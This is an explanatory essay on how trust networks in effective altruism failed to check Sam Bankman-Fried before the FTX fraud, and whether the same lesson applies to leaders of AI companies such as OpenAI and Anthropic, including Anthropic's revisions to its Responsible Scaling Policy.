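# The FTX collapse as a lesson about deference to charismatic leaders

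## Who vouched for Sam Bankman-Fried, and who warned about him

Sam Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2019 and ran it until it went bankrupt in November 2022, with more than $8 billion of its customers' money missing. A jury later convicted him of fraud. He was also one of the best-known donors in effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. After the collapse, many people in the movement concluded that they had trusted him because people they respected trusted him. People still disagree about whether that is the right lesson, and the debate has since extended to how far to trust the people who run AI companies.

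Deference means adopting someone's conclusion because they hold it, without checking the reasons. Everyone has to do this sometimes; a patient who takes a prescribed drug is usually deferring to the doctor. Problems start when people defer to others who are themselves deferring. In a trust network, people trust someone because others they trust do so. A hundred endorsements may then rest on what two or three people know, and anyone who counts the endorsements will think the evidence is much better than it is. Even without a network, a person can make the error called the halo effect, which is assuming that someone good in one respect, such as generosity or success, is good in others, such as honesty.

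### Alameda and the walkout of 2018

Bankman-Fried came into the effective altruism movement through Will MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and co-founder of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), one of its main organisations. They met in 2013, when he was an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Much of the early history comes from TIME's March 2023 investigation, *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*. According to TIME, MacAskill convinced him that he could do more good by taking a highly paid job in finance and giving the money away, which effective altruists call "earning to give". Bankman-Fried joined the trading firm Jane Street Capital and gave about half of his salary to charity. By late 2014, 80,000 Hours, a careers charity within the movement, had put him on its home page.

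In the autumn of 2017 Bankman-Fried left Jane Street and started Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm, with Tara Mac Aulay, a former chief executive of CEA. They planned to give half of the profits to EA causes. Almost all the first employees were EAs, according to Naia Bouscal, a former software engineer there, and so were the first backers. Luke Ding, a former currency trader, invested $6 million, and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and EA donor, lent the firm $110 million worth of the cryptocurrency ether. People who knew the firm told TIME that without EA donors it would have needed months to raise anything near that sum, and would never have got such favourable terms. The EA network thus supplied Alameda's staff and capital before the firm had a track record.

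Relations broke down within months. Executives who tried to introduce ordinary corporate controls came to believe that Bankman-Fried had taken dangerous shortcuts and hidden some of them. Bouscal recalled that the firm had no clear record of all its trades and did not know how much money it had, and that Bankman-Fried treated the money for running the firm and the money for trading as "all one pool."

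In early April 2018 four managers called Bankman-Fried into a meeting at the firm's offices in Berkeley, California. In a document that TIME later reviewed, they accused him of gross negligence, of misreporting numbers and of failing to tell investors about poor results, and wrote that "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain." They offered to buy him out if he resigned as chief executive and threatened to leave if he would not. He walked out without replying and refused the next day. The four resigned, and about half of the 30 or so employees left too. Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried's ethics in 2018* (2022) quotes a public statement by Mac Aulay that she left partly over "concerns over risk management and business ethics".

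### FTX, the collapse and the courts

Bankman-Fried moved to Hong Kong, rebuilt Alameda with a small group of allies and opened FTX in the spring of 2019. An exchange holds its customers' money while they trade, and he publicly assured FTX's customers that theirs was safe. Evidence at his trial showed that Alameda got hold of it in two ways. Before FTX had its own bank account, Alameda received customers' dollar deposits for it and spent them. Alameda also had a practically unlimited credit line on the exchange and did not have to post collateral, the assets a lender can seize when a loan goes bad. Bankman-Fried testified that he had believed the dollar deposits were either in a bank account or on their way to FTX.

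In early November 2022, the news site CoinDesk reported that most of Alameda's holdings were in FTT, a token that FTX itself had issued. The head of Binance, a rival exchange, then announced that his firm would sell its own FTT. Customers rushed to withdraw, FTX could not pay them, and on 11 November it filed for bankruptcy.

In November 2023 the jury found Bankman-Fried guilty on seven counts, and in March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Kaplan put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders, as Neumeister reported in *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (2026). A federal appeals court affirmed the conviction and sentence on 12 June 2026. Bankman-Fried had complained that the trial judge would not let him show that his investments were sound and that people would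 eventually get their money back. The appeals judges replied that he had defrauded customers as soon as he moved their money to Alameda, however strongly he believed he might return it, in a passage quoted in ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026).

That same month he applied to President Trump for a pardon, according to The Straits Times' *Convicted FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried seeking Trump pardon* (2026). In September he asked the Supreme Court to take his case. On 20 October he gave an interview from federal prison, still maintaining his innocence. The court had listed no date for deciding whether to hear the case by 23 October, when EconoTimes published *Bankman-Fried's $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026).

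The FTX bankruptcy estate has distributed 105% of the value of customers' allowed claims, EconoTimes reported, though it is still reconciling some disputed ones. It priced the claims as of the day FTX went bankrupt, so customers missed whatever their coins gained afterwards. The repayment bears less on trust than it might seem to, because people who vouched for Bankman-Fried were vouching for his honesty, and an honest man would not have moved customers' money.

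### The warnings

At least three people warned MacAskill about Bankman-Fried in 2018 and 2019, according to TIME, which drew on emails and on four people who knew of the conversations. Its sources said that warnings also reached Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who later ran Bankman-Fried's grant-making fund, and Holden Karnofsky, later co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Mac Aulay was among those who gave the warnings. The leaders were reportedly told that Bankman-Fried was untrustworthy, that colleagues had caught him lying in his first months at Alameda, that he kept poor accounts and refused standard business practices, and that he had manoeuvred to own the whole firm after promising otherwise.

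How the leaders took this is much less certain. Some sources told TIME that the leaders played the concerns down as the usual quarrels of a start-up, or as one person's word against another's. One senior EA figure wrote in an email to others that MacAskill had dismissed the worries as "rumor". Bouscal recalls that MacAskill "basically took Sam's side", but she was not on the call herself; she was waiting with her close friend Mac Aulay, who was on the phone. MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer detailed questions while an independent investigation was under way, and Karnofsky did not respond. MacAskill has since given his own account of his mistakes. A senior member of the movement said the message may have carried little weight because some leaders already distrusted Mac Aulay over internal politics during her time at CEA. If that is right, the network discounted the warning because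 of who gave it, and it had credited Bankman-Fried on the same basis.

One person with knowledge of the discussions told Semafor that trustees of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) considered allegations about Bankman-Fried's conduct at Alameda in 2018 and took no action. Bankman-Fried was himself a trustee of CEA's American arm until 2019, and CEA has not explained why he left.

Nobody who gave a warning foresaw the fraud. The former Alameda employees who spoke to TIME said they had no evidence of a particular crime and could not have imagined theft on such a scale. Prosecutors date the start of the fraud to 2019, after the walkout. A leader who believed every warning in 2018 would have thought Bankman-Fried was careless with accounts and willing to lie, but would have had no reason to expect that billions would go missing. If accurate, though, the warnings were ample reason not to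 recommend him, which requires far less evidence than predicting a fraud.

### Ben West's reply

Ben West, who quit Alameda in 2018, did not recognise the article's portrayal of Bankman-Fried. He had left a company he founded to join Alameda, stayed about three months, and largely blamed Bankman-Fried for how badly it had gone, so he had no obvious motive to be kind. Soon after the article appeared, he wrote about which parts of it his own experience confirmed and which it did not.

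He agreed that the accounts were bad, and he thought this was the most likely place where he could have made a better prediction, since a start-up with poor books may well still have them when it becomes a large company. He also thought Bankman-Fried was a bad chief executive, who never prepared for their meetings and played video games during conversations. He recalled that Alameda earned less in those months than it would have made by buying bitcoin and holding it.

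Other accusations did not fit West's experience. One person who raised concerns had told TIME that Bankman-Fried, when challenged, boasted that he could destroy his critics because MacAskill and Karnofsky would believe him over them. But West had told people applying to Alameda why they should not join, and Bankman-Fried had not minded. West's severance agreement also had no clause against disparaging the firm, which would be odd if Bankman-Fried were intent on silencing people. West was more than 80% confident that the truth was more complicated than the claim that Bankman-Fried had gone back on a deal over shares, though he admitted that someone had told him his understanding was wrong. The paperwork for West's own shares was never done, but Alameda paid him their value in cash when he quit, which he considered fair or better than fair.

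West's testimony does not refute the other accounts, since Bankman-Fried could have threatened a colleague who was trying to remove him and treated decently another who was only leaving. But it weakens the idea that everyone who worked with him in 2018 reached the same clear verdict on his character, which the leaders could then accept or ignore.

West concluded from this that warning signs are a fragile defence, because they protect people only if somebody notices them and others then argue over them until they are nearly certain. He preferred due diligence by default, whether or not anyone has raised an alarm. But FTX already had audited accounts and had passed the scrutiny of major investors, which West found baffling. The audits seem to have missed the problem partly because the auditors were not hired to examine FTX's internal controls, which the law does not require private companies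 to have audited. Semafor reported that after prosecutors charged another cryptocurrency donor, CEA also announced a due diligence policy for all donors and said it had hired an outside firm to research the larger ones. To catch the problem at FTX, such checks would have had to cover where customers' deposits were.

### The praise and the money

The warnings circulated mostly in private among a small number of people, while the praise was public. When FTX failed, 80,000 Hours still had Bankman-Fried on its home page and was sending new readers to an article that profiled him as one of three examples. Its co-founder Benjamin Todd told a conference in 2021 that Bankman-Fried's success was a further reason to aim high. In 2022 MacAskill wrote approvingly that Bankman-Fried was a vegan and drove a Corolla. These may well be virtues, but a frugal man can still misuse other people's money, and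 taking his car as a sign of good character in general is an example of the halo effect. A newcomer to EA in 2021 could find plenty of admiration for Bankman-Fried from people worth respecting, but had little chance of hearing about the conference room in Berkeley.

One early Alameda employee, who saw the behaviour and did not speak up, told TIME that Bankman-Fried's standing in EA and his closeness to MacAskill discouraged people from criticising him, particularly if they hoped to work for EA organisations later.

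MacAskill also supported Bankman-Fried outside the movement. In 2022, when Elon Musk was buying Twitter, MacAskill texted him to offer an introduction to Bankman-Fried, whom he called "my collaborator". Musk asked whether MacAskill vouched for him. "Very much so!" MacAskill replied, adding that Bankman-Fried was "very dedicated to making the long-term future of humanity go well". The exchange shows a trust network at work, with MacAskill answering a request for a personal guarantee by praising Bankman-Fried's ideals. Bankman-Fried put no money into the purchase, and the messages became public in the lawsuit over the sale.

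The FTX Future Fund, which Bankman-Fried and his colleagues financed and Beckstead ran, gave more than $160 million to EA causes in under nine months of 2022, according to TIME. About $33 million of it went to organisations connected to MacAskill: $17.9 million to Longview Philanthropy and $1.2 million to the Global Priorities Institute, where he held advisory posts, and $13.9 million to CEA. MacAskill was also an unpaid adviser to the fund. Nobody has accused the movement's leaders of a crime, but sums like these give people a reason not to ask where the money comes from. One person who had worked closely with MacAskill said that if Bankman-Fried had not been so rich, "nobody would have given him another chance".

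The dates only partly support the charge that greed explains the response to the warnings. The warnings began in the weeks before the April 2018 walkout and continued in the months after. Alameda lost about half its staff in that time, West considered it a failure, and the Future Fund was still about four years away. Personal loyalty or honest doubt about who was right explains the early response at least as well as greed does. Money better explains the later response, when Bankman-Fried had become a billionaire and the people who had heard the warnings had a strong incentive not to revisit them.

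## Four explanations of what went wrong

Some effective altruists blame misplaced trust for their part in the FTX affair. Others blame a failure to put scattered warnings together, and others a habit of relying on good people where a company needs a board and a finance chief. Still others think outsiders could have seen very little. MacAskill holds several of these views, but they call for different remedies. More suspicion among effective altruists would not have given FTX a board, and neither suspicion nor a board would necessarily have exposed a fraud that four people kept to themselves.

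### Misplaced trust

MacAskill set out his own lessons in April 2024. He argued against what he called "EA exceptionalism", the assumption that people in the movement are better than others in ways unrelated to effective altruism. He wrote that, without evidence to the contrary, we should expect effective altruists to be about average for people of their background, even in how likely they are to commit crimes.

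MacAskill thought that a "crazy halo effect" had surrounded Bankman-Fried and had surely influenced his own view. Before he began advising the Future Fund, he asked a successful cryptocurrency investor with no connection to EA for an opinion of Bankman-Fried. The investor replied, "He is a god." MacAskill also admitted that he had generally been too unwilling to consider that someone might be deceiving him, and too quick to assume that anyone who seemed to be on the EA team was honest.

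The investor's answer suggests that loyalty within the movement was only part of the problem, and so does an interview MacAskill gave that month, Clearer Thinking's *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?* (2024). He said that the former Alameda staff he was still in touch with had mostly changed their minds about Bankman-Fried as FTX grew. They decided that they had misjudged him or that he had matured, partly because leading venture capital firms had vetted the company. One former employee kept most of his life savings on FTX. They had seen for themselves how Bankman-Fried ran a business, but they set that aside because they assumed the investors knew better. If MacAskill remembers correctly, this is the clearest case of harmful deference in the affair, and the people they deferred to were financiers from outside EA.

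### Warnings that nobody pieced together

In *A personal reflection on SBF*, Nate Soares (2023) describes what he had heard about Bankman-Fried and how he responded. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, and several of his friends had worked at Alameda. When he heard about the 2018 walkout, he offered sympathy but asked no questions, because he made a point of ignoring community quarrels and Alameda looked finished. In late 2020 one of these friends told him more, and he came away thinking Bankman-Fried was unfair, ruthless and willing to break a handshake agreement. He still did not ask for details, partly because he believed the friend had signed an agreement not to criticise the firm.

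The friend asked whether it would be good or bad if Bankman-Fried had great success, and Soares said it would probably be good. He had taken the question to be about motives, and he thought Bankman-Fried really did want to help the world. So he weighed the good intentions against the stories of bad conduct and ended up unsure. He now calls this an error of reasoning, because a man can sincerely want to do good and still lie to people and mistreat them. He compares himself to someone with strong evidence that Mars is in the east and almost equally strong evidence that it is in the west. That person should ask whether Mars moves, rather than subtract one set of evidence from the other and lean slightly east.

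The error grew with Bankman-Fried's fortune. Each gift towards preventing pandemics or nuclear war seemed to count against the old complaints, although a sudden fortune is also consistent with unscrupulous methods. Soares urged his friend to speak out publicly and offered his support. But in the same conversation, as the friend later reminded him, Soares also argued that power in Bankman-Fried's hands was probably good for the world. The friend had already tried to warn other people, and remembered being told, more or less, that if sociopaths were going to hold power, they might as well be EA sociopaths.

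Soares would like the community to find ways to reward people for sharing what they know and to collect that knowledge in one place. He does not think that those who gave warnings should have shouted louder. MacAskill thinks that pooling people's opinions of Bankman-Fried might have helped only a little, because the pool would have included the many people who by then believed that the misgivings of 2018 were wrong or out of date.

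### Weak governance

MacAskill thinks knowing how badly FTX was governed would have helped far more. Governance means the boards, accounts, audits and rules that can check a leader whatever the leader's character. FTX had no working board, no risk department and no chief financial officer. MacAskill now recommends predicting people's behavior from their incentives and the checks on them.

MacAskill's best evidence is that Bankman-Fried did not act alone. Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, who held senior posts at FTX and Alameda, pleaded guilty to their parts in the fraud, and MacAskill had heard no misgivings about any of them. Everyone who spoke to MacAskill about Singh had found him kind, thoughtful and honest, so even excellent judges of character would presumably have trusted him. MacAskill also cites *Why They Do It*, Eugene Soltes's book about white-collar criminals, many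 of whom had good reputations before their crimes. He adds that the base rate of fraud (how often it happens across all similar companies) is surprisingly high, and that we should expect it to be higher in poorly regulated industries.

Some effective altruists replied that he had separated character from governance too sharply. MacAskill reads Soltes as saying that most fraudsters do not think of what they are doing as fraud, but Bankman-Fried's colleagues have said they knew what they were doing was wrong. The objection is a strong one, because character and governance were hard to separate at FTX. The managers who quit in 2018 had complained that Bankman-Fried would not accept ordinary controls, and four years later he was running a far larger company without those controls. How a founder treats boards and accountants is evidence of his character, and it is easier to check than his sincerity.

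James Fodor, a long-standing member of the movement, criticised EA itself in November 2022, describing FTX as the latest in a series of failures. In 2009 the Singularity Institute, as Soares's organisation was then called, lost more than $100,000 to theft under weak financial oversight. CEA kept poor records between 2016 and 2019, and its board supervised it too loosely. 80,000 Hours kept inadequate accounts in 2018. Fodor attributed these failures to small groups of young idealists who socialised together, sometimes dated each other, and relied on each other's good intentions. He wanted EA organisations to set rules for who answers to whom, how to record decisions and handle conflicts of interest, and how someone can safely complain about a powerful colleague. He admitted he had no data showing EA to be worse than comparable movements.

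Carla Zoe Cremer, who had criticised the movement before the collapse, made a related case in the Vox article *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023). She thought EA had become "increasingly insular, confident, and ignorant" and wanted a humbler, more decentralised movement that did not depend on the goodness of a few people. When readers joked about her having predicted the collapse, she agreed with the less flattering ones that her warnings had been too general to count as a prediction.

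Cremer and Fodor were writing largely about the movement's own institutions, and running a charity better would not have fixed FTX's lack of a finance chief. Their proposals are more relevant to how closely EA tied itself to Bankman-Fried. An independent board, for example, might have asked why some of a charity's trustees were also working for one of its largest donors.

### Little that outsiders could have seen

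Jeff Kaufman, whose work FTX money may have partly funded, argued in November 2022 that FTX had not been an obvious fraud from the start. Critics pointed to its huge reported profits, its base in the Bahamas, its young founders and its industry. Kaufman thought these were reasons to look closely but only weak evidence of wrongdoing. Professional investors had put about $2 billion into the company, including roughly $200 million from Sequoia Capital and $100 million each from SoftBank and the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan.

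The fact that venture capitalists missed the fraud is weak evidence that it was hard to spot, since they make many risky bets, expect some to fail and often do little checking. But Kaufman's readers pointed to others who had much more at stake and still missed it. Professional traders kept a large part of their capital on the exchange. Many FTX employees had their savings tied up in the company. Its lawyers and compliance staff had inside access and reputations to protect, and they resigned in large numbers when the news broke, which suggests they hadn't known either. An outsider at a charity had far less information than these people did.

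Kaufman nevertheless thought that this argument was too lenient on EA. Sequoia could lose only its stake, which it could write off. EA stood to lose what was probably its second-largest source of grants, and its reputation could end up worse than it had been before FTX. The movement had members who assess start-ups for a living, and it could have hired outsiders to help. One reader added that EA also had access to the story of the 2018 walkout, which most investors did not. Kaufman suspected that nobody vetted FTX because EA is a loose collection of people and organisations, and it was not clear whose job it was or whether someone was already quietly doing it. He was not sure that more vetting would have prevented the fraud.

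### Would independent judgment have caught the fraud?

People who judged FTX for themselves would probably not have seen the danger. On Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from its users, about 40 people estimated the chance that FTX would default on any customer funds over the year. Their estimate stood at 1.3% when forecasting closed in March 2022. It covered honest failure as well as theft, so they must have thought a large fraud even less likely. These forecasters had set out to judge the risk for themselves and saw hardly any, though one bad outcome does not prove that their estimate was wrong.

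The forecasters may have had only public information, but Soares had also heard the private complaints. Sometime between 5 and 7 November 2022, when FTX already looked shaky, a cryptocurrency trader asked him whether Bankman-Fried had stolen customers' money. Soares replied that he had heard Bankman-Fried was often unpleasant and had skirted regulations, but that he would be pretty surprised if the money was not there. He is glad that someone asked, because hindsight might otherwise have led him to remember being more suspicious than he was.

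A rough calculation shows that the warnings alone did not make a default likely. Suppose someone started with a 1.3% estimate of that risk and then learned everything the Alameda managers had alleged in 2018. If founders whose exchanges later default are five times as likely as other founders to attract such allegations, which is only a guess, the estimate rises to about 6%. To reach an even chance, they would have to be about 76 times as likely, and bitter splits are too common in start-ups for that. Soares thinks that if he had fitted his evidence together, he might have begun to suspect how Bankman-Fried had made his fortune. He would still have had only a suspicion, and Bankman-Fried's grant recipients were badly placed to demand a look at customers' deposits.

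### Would less trust have limited the harm?

A 6% chance of disaster is high enough to justify keeping Bankman-Fried off a home page, because withholding praise does little harm compared with having praised a fraudster. It is still far too low to justify accusing anyone of a crime.

After the collapse, one effective altruist gave the example of an old mafia boss who wants to buy malaria nets. It is better that he buys them, but the community should give him no standing in return. On this view, EA could have taken Bankman-Fried's money, and its mistake was to make him one of its public faces. MacAskill had taken a small step toward separating the two. He told Clearer Thinking that Bankman-Fried wanted all his philanthropy to use the name FTX Foundation. MacAskill thought it unwise to tie a charity to a cryptocurrency company and pushed for a separate brand, which became the Future Fund, but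 people still called it the FTX Future Fund.

It is much harder to say how many customers a cooler attitude would have saved. Soares thinks he might have been able to prompt a public account of the early days at Alameda. That might have led EA to keep more distance, which could have lowered Bankman-Fried's reputation and left somewhat fewer victims. His reputation for ethics did reach people with money. In a profile that Sequoia published, the writer called ethical behaviour FTX's competitive advantage and named Bankman-Fried as the person he would rather trust with his own money. But most customers presumably came to FTX to make money on an exchange that was easy to use and offered sophisticated trades, and few of them are likely to have cared what Oxford philosophers thought of its owner.

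EA could have limited its own losses more easily. Charities that doubted Bankman-Fried could have accepted his grants without building their plans around the next one, and the movement could have endorsed him in public less often. Everyone has some chance of turning out to be dishonest, so a leader who drops people on the faintest suspicion will drop mostly honest ones. But the complaints about Bankman-Fried came from several people who had worked with him, which made them much stronger grounds for caution than a faint suspicion.

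### The two inquiries and the calls for a wider one

Two formal inquiries examined Effective Ventures (EV), a pair of charities, one British and one American, that housed CEA, 80,000 Hours and other EA projects. EV commissioned one inquiry from the law firm Mintz, which conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents. Zach Robinson (2023) reported in *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV* that Mintz found no evidence that anyone at EV knew about the fraud. Halperin (2023), one of the investigators, confirmed this and added that the three colleagues who testified against Bankman-Fried had said only the four of them knew.

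EV published no further details. Robinson said that doing so could expose people who had spoken in confidence and could waive the charities' right to keep legal advice private. He accepted, though, that knowledge of a crime was not the only concern. EV paid the FTX estate $26.8 million, equal to everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022, and announced that it would turn its projects into independent organisations.

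The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, investigated whether the British charity's trustees had protected its money and how they had handled conflicts of interest. The Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024) praised the trustees for acting quickly after the collapse but found earlier weaknesses. One trustee was also chief executive of the FTX Foundation and another was an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund, so it was not always clear on whose behalf they were acting. Until October 2022, new trustees did not have to disclose potential conflicts. The charity did not follow its own financial procedures or review them regularly as its income grew, and it had no dedicated finance team until 2022. These findings support Fodor's picture of EA organisations. But the Commission found no evidence of unmanaged conflicts over the FTX money, or that any trustee had acted against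 the charity's interests.

The Commission did not ask why leaders of the movement had vouched for Bankman-Fried, and if Mintz did, EV did not publish the answer. In *Quick Update on Leaving the Board of EV*, Rebecca Kagan (2024) called for an outside investigation with public results. She had resigned from EV's American board the year before over how EV and the movement's leaders had acted before and after the collapse. She believed some leaders had ignored warning signs, promoted Bankman-Fried as a good person, and then shown no interest in reform.

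*We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership has handled SBF* (July 2024) sets out the case most fully. The post says it is very unlikely that any leader knew of the fraud or should have foreseen it, and asks instead about leaders' judgment and candour. Before Alameda existed, Bankman-Fried was one of the four largest donors to 80,000 Hours and had given at least a tenth of what it had raised. Some leaders therefore had a financial reason to think well of him even in 2018, which makes the charge of greed somewhat stronger than the date of the Future Fund suggests. MacAskill says that the complaints he heard from Alameda were about recklessness and bad management, and that he heard of the dispute only afterwards. TIME's sources contradict him on both points.

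According to a New Yorker report cited in the same post, someone told a private online group of EA leaders in July 2022 that a government investigator was looking into Bankman-Fried for a crime. One member of the group recalled "surprisingly little engagement". MacAskill does not remember seeing the message, and two years later no leader had publicly explained what anyone did about it.

Rob Bensinger asked the same question in *Why hasn't EA done an SBF investigation and postmortem?* (2024), and someone involved in the movement's response gave him several practical reasons. Lawyers were advising people not to talk, old confidentiality agreements were an obstacle, and many leaders felt they already knew what had happened. That October, Robinson acknowledged in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (2024) that EV had made mistakes that harmed the community.

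A commenter on Kagan's post argued that a wider review would teach people little. The commenter asked readers to imagine a bank that detected fraud by hoping its executives would hear rumours. After a theft, the bank would need proper controls rather than a study of how its executives could listen better. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, replied that EA's leaders were still relying on rumours and would not look for anything better until someone showed in detail how rumours had failed. Another participant objected to the word "rumours", since former colleagues had described serious dishonesty they had seen at first hand. That person wanted to know whether any leader had thought Bankman-Fried might well be dishonest and had judged it worth backing him anyway.

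## Whether the lesson applies to the leaders of AI companies

MacAskill himself connected FTX with AI companies in 2024. He wrote that having "good people" in charge does not make up for weak governance, and added that the future behaviour of AI companies was particularly on his mind.

The comparison best fits Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021, including Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and his sister Daniela, its president. Like Bankman-Fried, Dario Amodei shared the movement's aims early. He was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to give a tenth of one's income to effective charities, and he once shared a house with Karnofsky, who later married Daniela. Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and Dustin Moskovitz, the main funder of Open Philanthropy, all invested early in Anthropic. FTX put in about $500 million,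 and its bankruptcy estate sold the stake in 2024 for roughly $1.3 billion.

People close to the movement also hold senior posts. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025. That year Zach Robinson, by then chief executive of CEA, was a member of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors. Outsiders see little of what happens inside an AI lab, so many rely on what friends who work there tell them.

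The resemblance means that Anthropic's good reputation within the effective altruism movement may depend on what a few people know. It is not evidence of wrongdoing, because an entirely trustworthy company founded by effective altruists would look the same.

### OpenAI's board and Sam Altman

The movement had backed an AI lab before. In 2017 Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, and Karnofsky took a seat on its board. Bensinger, who works on communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), recalls that when his colleagues voiced early doubts in private, people told them it was crucial to support Sam Altman and Elon Musk because Demis Hassabis, who ran the rival lab DeepMind, was untrustworthy.

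On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Unlike FTX, which had no working board, OpenAI had directors with the legal power to remove their leader. Within days nearly all the staff had threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had voted for the dismissal but then changed sides. Mira Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive, also changed sides. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

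People disagree about how much effective altruism had to do with this. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, thinks the board dismissed Altman for lying to it. He notes that, as far as he knows, Adam D'Angelo, whose vote the board needed, was not an effective altruist. Another participant in the same discussion replied that, whatever the directors' motives, the fight soon became a referendum on EA and AI safety, which was why Murati and Sutskever changed sides. If so, the staff were responding more to who made the accusation than to whether it was true, much as some EA leaders may have discounted Mac Aulay's warnings about Bankman-Fried.

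The episode suggests that a proper board might not have been enough at FTX. A board can remove a popular leader only if staff and investors are willing to carry on without him. OpenAI's directors gave the public almost no evidence for their charge, so employees had to choose between a leader they knew and a one-line accusation. Bankman-Fried had survived the 2018 revolt in a similar way, by staying until his accusers left.

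### What Anthropic promised

Mikhail Samin, an AI safety advocate, made a long case against Anthropic in late 2025. He thinks its leaders have repeatedly dropped commitments that became inconvenient. He has also urged the company's employees to stop deferring to Dario Amodei on politics.

One of his charges is that Amodei privately led several people to believe that Anthropic would build the most capable models for research but release only models that rivals had already matched, to avoid speeding up the race. Moskovitz took this as a commitment, and Samin reports that Nishad Singh of FTX did too. The writer Gwern Branwen got the same impression from a conversation with Amodei in October 2022. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and advertised it as better than its peers on most common tests.

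Some employees have said that holding back was the company's strategy at the time, not an explicit commitment. Anthropic withheld the first Claude from the public in 2022, and in 2023 it wrote that it aimed to be "thoughtful" about demonstrating frontier capabilities, which is much weaker than a promise never to lead. Outsiders cannot determine what Amodei said in private, but an investor who cared whether he had made such a promise should have asked for it in writing.

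There is plenty of written evidence in the dispute over Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company thinks more dangerous models require. Anthropic (2023) called the first version a "public commitment" to a framework that would evolve over time. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, said the company was adopting its own unilaterally. It called the "commitment to pause the scaling" of models whenever safety measures fell behind perhaps the most notable part of the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens with the same promise, committing the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

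In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) replaced this with a list of measures it would take whatever its rivals did, and a separate list of recommendations for the whole industry. It added safety goals that it called "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and promised to publish reports on the risks of its models every three to six months. People who had believed that Anthropic was promising to pause on its own had therefore read the earlier documents correctly. One critic recalled hearing from employees more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance.

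Samin says that Anthropic had already weakened the policy quietly, and the company's records partly bear him out:

| Earlier commitment | What happened to it | What Anthropic disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Manage plans and finances so that the company could afford a pause | Dropped after the 2023 version, according to Samin | No mention in the 2024 and 2025 entries of its public log |
| Define the tests for the next safety level before training models at the current one | Dropped in October 2024, according to Samin | No mention in the log; Samin quotes an acknowledgement from the changelog of version 2.1 |
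| Protect models against theft by sophisticated insiders | Excluded from the required security standard in May 2025 | Announced in the log as a "minor revision" |

Anthropic (2026) keeps the log on its website, and the changelog is at the end of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025). The change on insiders came about a week before the company first released a model under the stricter standard. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who has collaborated with Anthropic, thought the change might significantly reduce security.

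Karnofsky led the 2026 rewrite and defends it, though he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had made a binding commitment. He argues that the old policy had begun to distort the company's judgment, because if declaring a model dangerous would force a halt, everyone involved is under pressure to find it safe. He says he felt that pressure but does not think it led to unreasonable decisions.

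Karnofsky also thinks the next safety levels were out of reach. They would have required protecting models from state-backed thieves, perhaps within two years, and he believes no company could do that without something close to a pause. In his view, halting alone would have helped less careful rivals, and the evidence of danger was too ambiguous to move governments. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* identifies this collective action problem as the company's main justification. Karnofsky adds that he never saw a voluntary pause as the point of such policies. The original proposal, which he helped the nonprofit METR develop in 2023, let a company continue in some circumstances if others would not stop.

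In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz treats the change as a matter of trust and notes that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments. Karnofsky can explain what he intended, but that doesn't settle what the company led people to expect. A commenter also objected that he stands to become very rich through his marriage. These are good reasons not to take his word for it, but he published his argument at length, so readers can assess it for themselves. Other critics said people had chosen careers based on the old promise. Karnofsky replied that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who promised what to whom.

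Samin's most general argument is that if Anthropic's leaders were simply learning, some of their changes of mind would make the company stricter, yet they keep making it more like its competitors. The record is less one-sided, since in April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. The commitments that could have stopped the company from training models did mostly loosen, but competition would produce that pattern even if its leaders were honest. Karnofsky may be right about all of these changes, but outsiders would still have been wrong to treat Anthropic's policy as a guarantee, because the company could rewrite it.

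### Candour

In 2025 Daniela Amodei told Wired that she was "not the expert on effective altruism" and thought the term was a bit outdated. Amanda Askell, an early Anthropic employee and MacAskill's former wife, said she had met effective altruists at the company but that EA was not a theme there. A post on the EA Forum soon listed the company's many ties to the movement and called the remarks dishonest. Its author trusted Anthropic less, reasoning that people who are evasive about something so easy to check may be evasive when more is at stake.

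One defender replied that most of the personal ties were over ten years old, that EA had changed a great deal since, and that the whole complaint rested on 44 quoted words. An Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist found the quotations misleading on their own, but thought that almost anyone would look bad if a journalist picked out their worst lines. The remarks do play down a close connection. Another commenter pointed out that one would expect such remarks from a large company, and was more troubled that people were surprised. He thought they had assumed that commitment to EA protects people from the influence of money and power, which the FTX affair should have taught them to doubt.

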